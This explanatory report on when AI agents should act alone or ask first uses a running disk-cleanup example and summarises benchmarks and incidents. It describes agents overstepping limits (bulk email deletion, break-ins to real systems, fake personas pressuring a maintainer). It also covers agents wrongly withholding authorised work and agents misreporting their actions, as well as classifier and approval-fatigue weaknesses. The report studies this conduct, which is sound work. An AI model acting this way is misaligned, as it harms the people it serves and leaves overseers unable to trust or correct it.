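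Agents that contacted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. This association does not establish that asking reduces overreach, because Zhang and colleagues did not assign some agents to ask and others to keep quiet. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 per cent, and a model that asks more may also be more careful in other ways. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area, Zhang and colleagues still found that the odds of overreach were 40 per cent lower when the agent had asked. But some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, which would both prompt a question and prevent overreach.

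The principal in these tests also answered more reliably than most people would. It was a language model that replied every time the agent wrote to it and was instructed to refuse every action on the task's forbidden list. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone concludes that asking causes agents to overstep less.

The scripted principal refuses the listed actions every time, so the script also excludes the deviations that matter most to people who favour acting first, which are those the principal is glad of afterwards. If the disk case were one of the tasks, deleting the exports would count as overreach whether or not anyone needed them. The 19.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often an agent is wrong when it believes that breaking a rule would help. Pochampally points out that the benchmark measures only overreach, so an agent that asked needlessly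 about every step could still get a perfect score.

### Rules the agent has never seen

Agents sometimes overreach because they lack information. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted the backup.

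Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and recorded about 7,500 runs. They tested each candidate scenario with a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent, and kept it only if the overeager agent set off traps that the cautious one avoided. The rise in Claude Code's overreach from zero to 17.1 per cent when limits were not stated came from a smaller, hand-picked set of 76 scenarios and from runs with the model GLM-4.6. When they also randomly varied the wording, the clutter in the folder and other features, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits evidently helps, but how much depends on the task.

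Some products use a second model to check each action before the agent carries it out. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested such checkers and found that they approved most out-of-scope actions when given only the user's original request. Stronger models did no better overall, because most of the limits depended on rules that the checkers had not been given. Stating those rules reduced both wrongful approvals and needless blocks. Even with the rules stated, the checkers in commercial products approved between 8 and 26 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, and this was close to a best case because the rules came from the researchers' own answer key. The checker in OpenAI's Codex gave most of the out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved some of them.

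The disk agent has the same problem if nobody has told it about the company's audit requirements. A more capable model might think to look for such requirements, but it cannot work out one that only its principal knows about.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, either. Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared such files with 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 real projects. The agents complied more often than not, but this average hid large differences between instructions. They followed some consistently and almost never followed others.

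A principal who checks only the finished work may not notice that an agent also made changes outside the task. In the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests, coding agents often appeared to complete a task while changing things nobody had asked them to touch. On file-management jobs, the worst performers modified unrelated files in 21.5 per cent of cases. One cause was that agents tended to act before reading the relevant parts of the project.

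### Weighing the damage

The case for letting an agent act depends on the agent weighing possible losses against possible gains. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake would do more damage. They built 69 kinds of maintenance task, based on documented incidents and the behaviour of real tools, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, or 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared or live system. Within each task, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

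The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would have spread. In the disk case, if the possible loss rises from 30 to 90, the certainty the agent needs before acting should rise from 75 to 90 per cent. An agent that is almost as willing to act when a mistake would spread as when it would stay contained cannot be weighing the loss properly.

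This result comes from five combinations of model and harness, with models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4 that are no longer the strongest available. Ji and colleagues also tested two levels of danger, which they conveyed only through the wording of the instruction. But the pattern was similar in all five.

The agents responded more to uncertainty about which object the user meant, but not enough. When the instruction identified the object exactly, agents acted correctly and went no further than necessary in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6 per cent, and agents acted on the wrong object in 75.1 per cent of these runs. Across all runs, including those where the agent did nothing, the five combinations crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

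Agents also asked more questions as the object became harder to identify, but hardly more as the danger increased. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas recognizing danger does not reveal a missing fact to ask about. At 02:00, however, the agent may know exactly which files it would delete and still need to ask permission.

Whether an agent asks when in doubt depends partly on its harness. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8 per cent of its runs inside OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5 per cent inside another, where it more often stopped without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking questions helps. Qu and colleagues found an even larger difference between harnesses: Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 per cent of its runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks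 before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, 74.8 per cent against 69.9 per cent across the models they compared, although Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out. In AuthorizationBench, where every agent could contact the principal, the three harnesses differed by less than two percentage points. To know whether an agent can be trusted to hold back, a principal has to test the model and its harness together.

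### An instruction that dropped out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her computer to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

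Yue blames the size of her inbox. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software compresses the earlier part into a summary, and she believes her instruction was lost that way. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also wondered whether a leftover instruction to "be proactive" may have contributed, though she had previously removed every one she could find.

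If Yue is right, the agent never decided that breaking her rule would serve her, because the rule was no longer in its context. An agent with excellent judgment could fail in the same way. Every position in the debate faces this problem, because a summary can omit the 90-day limit in a standing permission as easily as an instruction to ask. The principal can reduce the risk by having the software restore the instruction after each compression, or by putting the limit in a program that checks every deletion.

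Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue called her trust in it a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was too small to trigger the compression, so the trial could not have revealed the fault, no matter how long it ran.

### Reading the evidence to suit the task

Even an agent that still has its instructions can misread the facts they depend on. In September 2026 Anthropic published a reassessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In each test, the model was asked to find a secret in a fictional company's system and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to Anthropic's first account, from July, the models lacked the monitoring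 and filters that protect the public versions but had their normal safety training.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, which it calls *biased reasoning*, and had been reckless about the harm they might do.

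The best evidence of biased reasoning comes from showing a model the same facts in a different setting. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it stopped doing so once it had committed to a plan. The gap was smaller for an internal research model, at 31 against 66 per cent, while it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

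Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional one and the model could reach it. When Anthropic paused copies of the session and asked whether the model was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. It questioned its authority unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of the re-runs.

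A reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 session saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the message was the last thing it read before its next step, but after three more turns it stopped in only 40 per cent.

The same bias would undermine the disk agent's estimate. Suppose it has spent an hour preparing to clear the exports when it notices that someone opened one of the files last week. An agent seeing the folder for the first time would probably take this as a warning, but one committed to the deletion might decide that it was only a routine scan. Its 80 per cent estimate would then be too high because the rule was keeping it from finishing the job.

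Some of the pressure came from having no acceptable way to stop. In one incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried eight times, and between attempts it looked for other ways in and broke into an outside system. The internal research model also lost its target partway through. When Anthropic replayed that session with a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing the target.

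Newer models did better in a simulated version of these situations, but still performed poorly. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

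The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

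AISI attributes this partly to difficult tasks and to faulty prompts that led some agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not tell whether or when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

Tidying files is very different from breaking into a system as instructed, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Its prompts also did not say which systems were in scope, so the models were not overriding a clear prohibition. The incidents are still relevant to the disk example because the models' reasoning was dishonest even though they were pursuing the task they had been given and showed no sign of a goal of their own.

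### A hundred agents and one folder

The problem grows when many agents can take the same step. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that if any member of a group can do something that affects all the others, and each acts on their own judgment, the group will act more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good. This is because one member who overestimates the step's value can take it however cautious the others are.

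Suppose that 100 agents can all delete the exports, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one deletes the exports is therefore about 87 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages members of such a group from acting alone. The inaction of others should matter to an agent, as an example shows. Suppose the exports are equally likely to be needed or disposable before anyone looks, and each agent's independent check is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent whose check comes out "disposable" is 80 per cent sure. If it then learns that two others checked the same files and concluded they were needed, its confidence should drop to 20 per cent. An agent that finds an obvious solution untouched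 should ask whether others have already considered and rejected it.

Copies of one model make correlated errors because they have had the same training. An argument that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. The table compares three cases in which every agent has a 0.02 chance of acting wrongly. In the middle row, there is a 0.01 chance that a shared flaw makes all 100 agents act wrongly, and the rest of each agent's risk is independent.

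| How the errors of the 100 agents are related | Chance that at least one acts wrongly | Chance that all 100 do | Average number that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | practically 0 | 2 |
| Half of each agent's risk is shared | 64% | 1% | 2 |
| Identical | 2% | 2% | 2 |

If all 100 agents have access to the same folder, correlated errors are better than independent ones, because the first wrong deletion does all the damage and nights with any wrong deletion are much rarer when the agents err together. But if each agent works for a different company, independent errors would destroy about two companies' files on an average night. Identical errors would do nothing on most nights and occasionally destroy the files of all 100 companies. The average loss is the same, but losing everything at once is much harder to recover from, especially if the companies depend on one another or on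 the same people for repairs.

Correlated errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of an answer can be 94 per cent sure if an independent, equally reliable colleague gives the same answer. If the second opinion comes from a copy that makes all the same mistakes, the agent should still be only 80 per cent sure.

The Opus 4.7 incident is a real example of a shared error. In four separate runs of the same test, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Agents can also pass errors on through what they leave behind. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

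However, the fresh copies of Mythos 5 disagreed sharply with the one in the middle of the task, so copies of the same model can reach different judgments. The working copy could see its own plan and hours of its earlier reasoning. A fresh copy that sees only the evidence may therefore catch a mistake the working copy made because it was committed to its plan, but not one that comes from training. In the disk case, the fresh copy should receive the list of files and their history without the first agent's argument for deleting them.

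### When asking less would be justified

A principal can collect evidence about an agent's judgment without risk. Before asking each question, the agent records what it would do on its own and how sure it is, then waits for the answer as usual. The principal compares these records with the answers and, where possible, with what later happened to the files. This resembles the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed for obedient robots.

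How much evidence the principal needs depends on what the agent would do instead of acting. Suppose the principal is available and always answers correctly, and that asking loses 0.3 units on the scale of the disk example. Acting without asking is then better only if fewer than one in 100 of the deletions the agent would choose are wrong, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 30 units is an expected loss of 0.3. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is that low, the principal needs about 300 independent cases without a mistake.

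If nobody can answer, the agent only has to do better than holding. Deletion is then worthwhile if fewer than a quarter of the agent's choices are wrong, and 11 cases without a mistake would show that with the same confidence. An agent could therefore earn permission to act when its questions go unanswered long before it earned permission to stop asking. Both permissions would require more cases if a wrong deletion cost more than 30.

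These figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Replaying one night 300 times would mostly measure the same judgment again. The record also needs long sessions in which the software has compressed the agent's memory, which Yue's weeks with a small inbox did not include. It also needs tasks that the agent cannot finish without breaking a rule. Anthropic's tests before release failed to reveal how severe the problem was because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits.

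Tests should include some cases where the principal would have welcomed the deviation. Without them, an agent that never deviates would have a perfect record, and the results would not show whether it can tell a good exception from a bad one. None of the benchmarks by Zhang, Qu, Ji and their colleagues includes real principals who could judge whether a deviation was welcome. Zhang and colleagues also limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, so their results cannot show how agents behave after hours of work.

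The principal can also test the agent's judgment by changing one fact at a time. If a deletion would affect a live system instead of a test copy, the agent should require more certainty before acting. If a fresh copy of the model is given the same evidence without the history of the task, it should usually reach the same conclusion. An agent that fails either test has not earned more freedom, even if it has made few mistakes, because its cases may have been easy.

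Good results would justify relaxing the rule only for the kind of decision the principal tested. An agent that has judged 300 sets of old exports correctly may have learned which files this company's departments still use, but its record isn't evidence that it knows when to make a payment or silence an alarm.

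## What asking costs, and what an approval is worth

Until an agent has earned the right to act alone, it has to ask a person first. Asking takes the person's time and, as the off-switch calculation showed, adds nothing if the person approves every request without reading it.

### Delay, interruption and unfinished work

Delay matters most when a deadline is close. At other times, an agent can often work on something else while it waits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that tracks which later steps depend on an action awaiting approval, suspends only those and continues with the rest. The disk agent could finish its other maintenance this way, but the orders depend on the step awaiting approval.

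Interruptions burden the principal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of working faster. Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request.

A well-timed question can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54 per cent faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points than when they confirmed it only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred the intermediate checks. An early correction presumably keeps the agent from building more steps on a mistake.

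Some work never gets done because the agent stops when it already has permission. In tests by Serdar and Mertayak, models wrongly held 28.1 per cent of authorised work. One scenario proposed an increase in a customer's credit limit. Signed fairness checks had cleared it, but it resembled a public controversy about Apple Card, and all 30 model configurations held it back. The overall rate of wrongful holding falls to 19.4 per cent without 17 scenarios to which the software had added its own risk flag, and rises to 41.1 per cent if the majority view of three independent raters replaces the benchmark's answers. On every version of the count, models allowed unsafe work in less than 2 per cent of cases.

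Those models only judged descriptions of actions. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools and 4,000 tasks to carry out. Each set of four tasks shared the same tools and workflow but varied in how risky the task looked and whether it was allowed. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 per cent of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures were probably ordinary mistakes. But for 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common failure within a matched pair was to block the forbidden action and leave the permitted task undone.

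Kimi K3 blocked the same 99.5 per cent of forbidden actions but completed 58.7 per cent of the permitted tasks, so a system can be this safe and still finish more of its work. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten systems, it raised completion of risky-looking permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of routine-looking forbidden actions by an average of 5.4 points. Developers can therefore reduce needless stopping without accepting more overreach.

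### Approval by habit

People who see many approval requests tend to start approving them without reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard this *approval fatigue* as a core vulnerability.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic account gave 93 per cent. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

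Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

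Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than that. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a request to delete the exports might get more attention than most.

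Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. The same problem affects any test of an agent's judgment that compares its predictions with its principal's answers. If the principal answers by habit, an agent with 300 correct predictions may have learned only that the principal always clicks "yes".

Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending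 money. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which left most decisions for later. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of this group separately and the group saw only the actions that their rules had not settled.

Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Among people who decided on each action separately, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many may have been glad of the phone call, and approving a useful action is not a failure of supervision.

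### Letting a classifier answer

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code on most plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

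The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. After a block, the agent is supposed to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do. If it has no way to reach a user, it ends the run. In the full-disk case, ending the run would save the exports, but the orders would be lost.

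On its own, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases of overreach. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent, or about 40 in a sample of 10,000, but raised missed overreach to 17 per cent, an uncertain figure because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The disk agent would make the same mistake if it treated general permission to maintain the system as permission to delete the exports.

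In the later test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that 11 per cent of the commands still got through and wants more independent evidence. Anthropic compared auto mode with a typical user clicking through prompts, not with careful review, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

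A classifier's clearance also doesn't count as the principal's confirmation. A company that turns on auto mode has accepted an automatic check on its agent, but an instruction to "delete nothing without confirmation" still requires a person to approve deletions. The classifier is more useful to such a company for removing routine questions, so that someone has time to read the important ones.

### How experienced users supervise

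Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or someone interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

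This works for a coding task that drifts off course over ten minutes, but it works badly for an irreversible deletion, which may be over before anyone reacts.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 per cent were to gather test results, and only 11 per cent were to get approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

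In the same study, Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and judged only 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in every 125. Much of this activity was coding, though, and an agent that handles correspondence would take irreversible actions more often.

Approving a plan at the start is another way to reduce interruptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites, in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people stop such actions to the same degree once they appeared. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a decision was needed.

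*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details. For example, a principal who approves "keep enough disk space free" may not realise that this could mean deleting another department's files.

### What a yes covers

An approval shows, at most, that someone accepted what the request described. Even an accurate request can leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

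Researchers tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With a short description of the action, reviewers approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3 per cent when the screen added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth version contained the same facts as the third, but put the instruction first and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, and reviewers who used it approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests.

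Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final drop was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, down from 91.7 per cent with the simplest screen to 85.8 per cent with the last, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At that pace, someone with ten minutes could review about 18 requests. If they had 100 to review in that time, they would have six seconds for each.

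The agent also chooses when to ask and how to word the question. An agent that asks about the exports after 50 trivial prompts is more likely to get a yes, whether or not it planned this. If its developer rewards it for finishing tasks, it may learn that brief, reassuring requests work best. An outsider could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that software should limit how much it sends to a tired reviewer, since too many questions can make the system less safe.

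An approval also means little if a refusal would not have changed what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not affect the action that followed. An approval counts as control only if the software waits for it and a refusal stops that exact action. It takes an audit to establish whether the agent then does only what the principal approved.

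### A poor request and a good one

At 02:00 the disk agent could send this message:

> Disk almost full! OK to clean up some old exports so we don't lose tonight's orders?

All of this is true, but it makes "yes" the easy answer. It mentions the loss from waiting and leaves out the loss from being wrong. "Clean up" could mean moving the files or compressing them. The principal would also have to remember the rule against deletion without help, half asleep. A better request might read:

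> I need a decision by 03:50 about an exception to your rule "delete nothing without confirmation". At about 04:00 the order disk will be full and we will start losing orders. I propose to delete the 212 files on the attached list. They have no backup, so the deletion would be permanent. I think there is a one in five chance that somebody still needs them. I have already compressed the logs, but that was not enough. You could instead let me move the files to the archive server, which I don't have permission to use. If you don't answer, I will delete nothing and keep trying to reach you and the duty manager.

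The agent starts the message with the deadline and the rule, so a principal who reads only the first sentence knows why it is asking. It names the exact files and says that nobody could restore them. Mentioning the archive server may be the most useful part, because a yes-or-no question about deletion would have left out an option that saves both the orders and the exports. The last sentence prevents the agent from treating silence as consent. If the principal had granted a standing permission for this emergency, that sentence should instead describe what the permission allows.

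The agent shouldn't be the only source for these facts. Software can list the files and show when people last opened them and whether a backup exists, while the agent supplies its reasons and estimate. Hossain and colleagues built their screen from a separate record of the agent's actions, for much the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier.

Suppose the principal approves a share *a* of harmless deletions and a share *b* of harmful ones. If an answer arrives in time, asking about the exports is worth 0.8 × 10 × *a* − 0.2 × 30 × *b*, or 8*a* − 6*b*. The table applies this formula to rates from the two experiments. Those experiments involved other tasks, so the results only illustrate how much the quality of an answer can matter.

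| How the principal answers | Harmless deletions approved | Harmful deletions approved | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Like reviewers with the fullest screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues | 85.8% | 24.2% | 5.4 |
| Like reviewers with the simplest screen in that study | 91.7% | 55.0% | 4.0 |
| Like Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 100% (assumed) | 95% | 2.3 |
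| Yes to everything | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

### The reply from those who would act first

Those who would act first can point out that every figure in the last column applies only if someone answers. If the chance of an answer is one in ten and the agent holds off without one, asking is worth 0.54 with the best screen and 0.40 with the simplest, while deleting at once is worth 2. A better message also takes longer to read, so a company that wants careful answers has to ask fewer questions and let the agent decide more for itself.

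They can add that approval given out of habit may be worse than none. It adds little protection, but it lets the agent's developer say that a person agreed to the deletion. If the agent had acted and reported, it would be clear that the agent had made the decision.

These objections are strong reasons not to ask about everything. Better requests reduce misunderstandings and can reveal options the agent is not allowed to take by itself. If requests are also rare, people should be less likely to approve them out of habit, although Yan's results give reason for doubt. Better requests do not shorten the wait for an answer or help an agent that stops when it already has permission. That agent needs better judgment about when to ask.

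But reporting afterwards only helps if someone reads the report. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that when people supervise agents less closely, checking moves elsewhere, some of it to after the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 52.3 per cent of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished. A principal too busy to read 100 requests a day is unlikely to read 100 explanations, and the hospital whose staff overrode its access rules could not realistically audit its log. The exports are still there in the morning if nobody reads the agent's question, though the orders may be gone. But when an agent deletes files and nobody reads its report, the department may not discover the loss for months.

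## Can an agent's account of its own rule-breaking be trusted?

Suppose the disk agent deletes the exports at 03:50 and its principal reads the explanation at 09:00. Justifying a deletion after the fact requires four things. Somebody has to notice that the agent broke the rule. The explanation has to include every fact that matters, even those that count against the agent. The reason it gives has to be the real reason for the deletion. And somebody must still be able to repair any damage.

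An agent can meet some of these and fail others. It might immediately admit to deleting files that nobody can restore, or give a complete and accurate list of the files it deleted but a false reason for choosing them.

### Ten weeks in the records

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. It had seen nobody, and the site didn't include a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic was having the model make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

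Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then, but afterwards found it in their own records. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

It isn't clear that the model broke a rule. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change this view.

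The incident is still a good example of late discovery, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the model tried to hide the tip, and both Anthropic and the police had a record of it for ten weeks. A duty to report deviations might not have helped, since an agent that sees nothing wrong with an action has no reason to report it.

Finding rule-breaking by searching the records afterwards is hard. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained a break-in from January that the company did not find until August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no other incidents as serious, but few companies could search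 on that scale.

After the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic shut down the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The disk agent's principal has an easier job, because the server can notify them whenever anyone deletes more than a few files, whether or not the agent reports it.

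### Reports that don't match the facts

An agent that reports promptly can still get the facts wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and each had an owner.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Later she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash carried out the reset and claimed that the secret was gone. But the reset had only affected Ash's own machine, and the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash had lost access to its email, and the owner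 had to set up that access again by hand.

The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work" and presented the episode as confirmation that it could refuse harmful requests, even from people in authority. Anyone who read only this post would have thought that the email was gone and that Ash had handled the matter well.

Another agent, Jarvis, left things out. A researcher posing as a stranger asked it to list every email its owner had received in the past 12 hours, and it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it listed 18 and explained the discrepancy. Jarvis should not have given a stranger any of them, but an agent could also leave items out of a list of files it had deleted. If the disk agent reported only six of 18 deleted files, the department that owned the other 12 would not know to look for them. Asking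 the agent to check again may fix this, but a principal who doesn't doubt the list won't ask.

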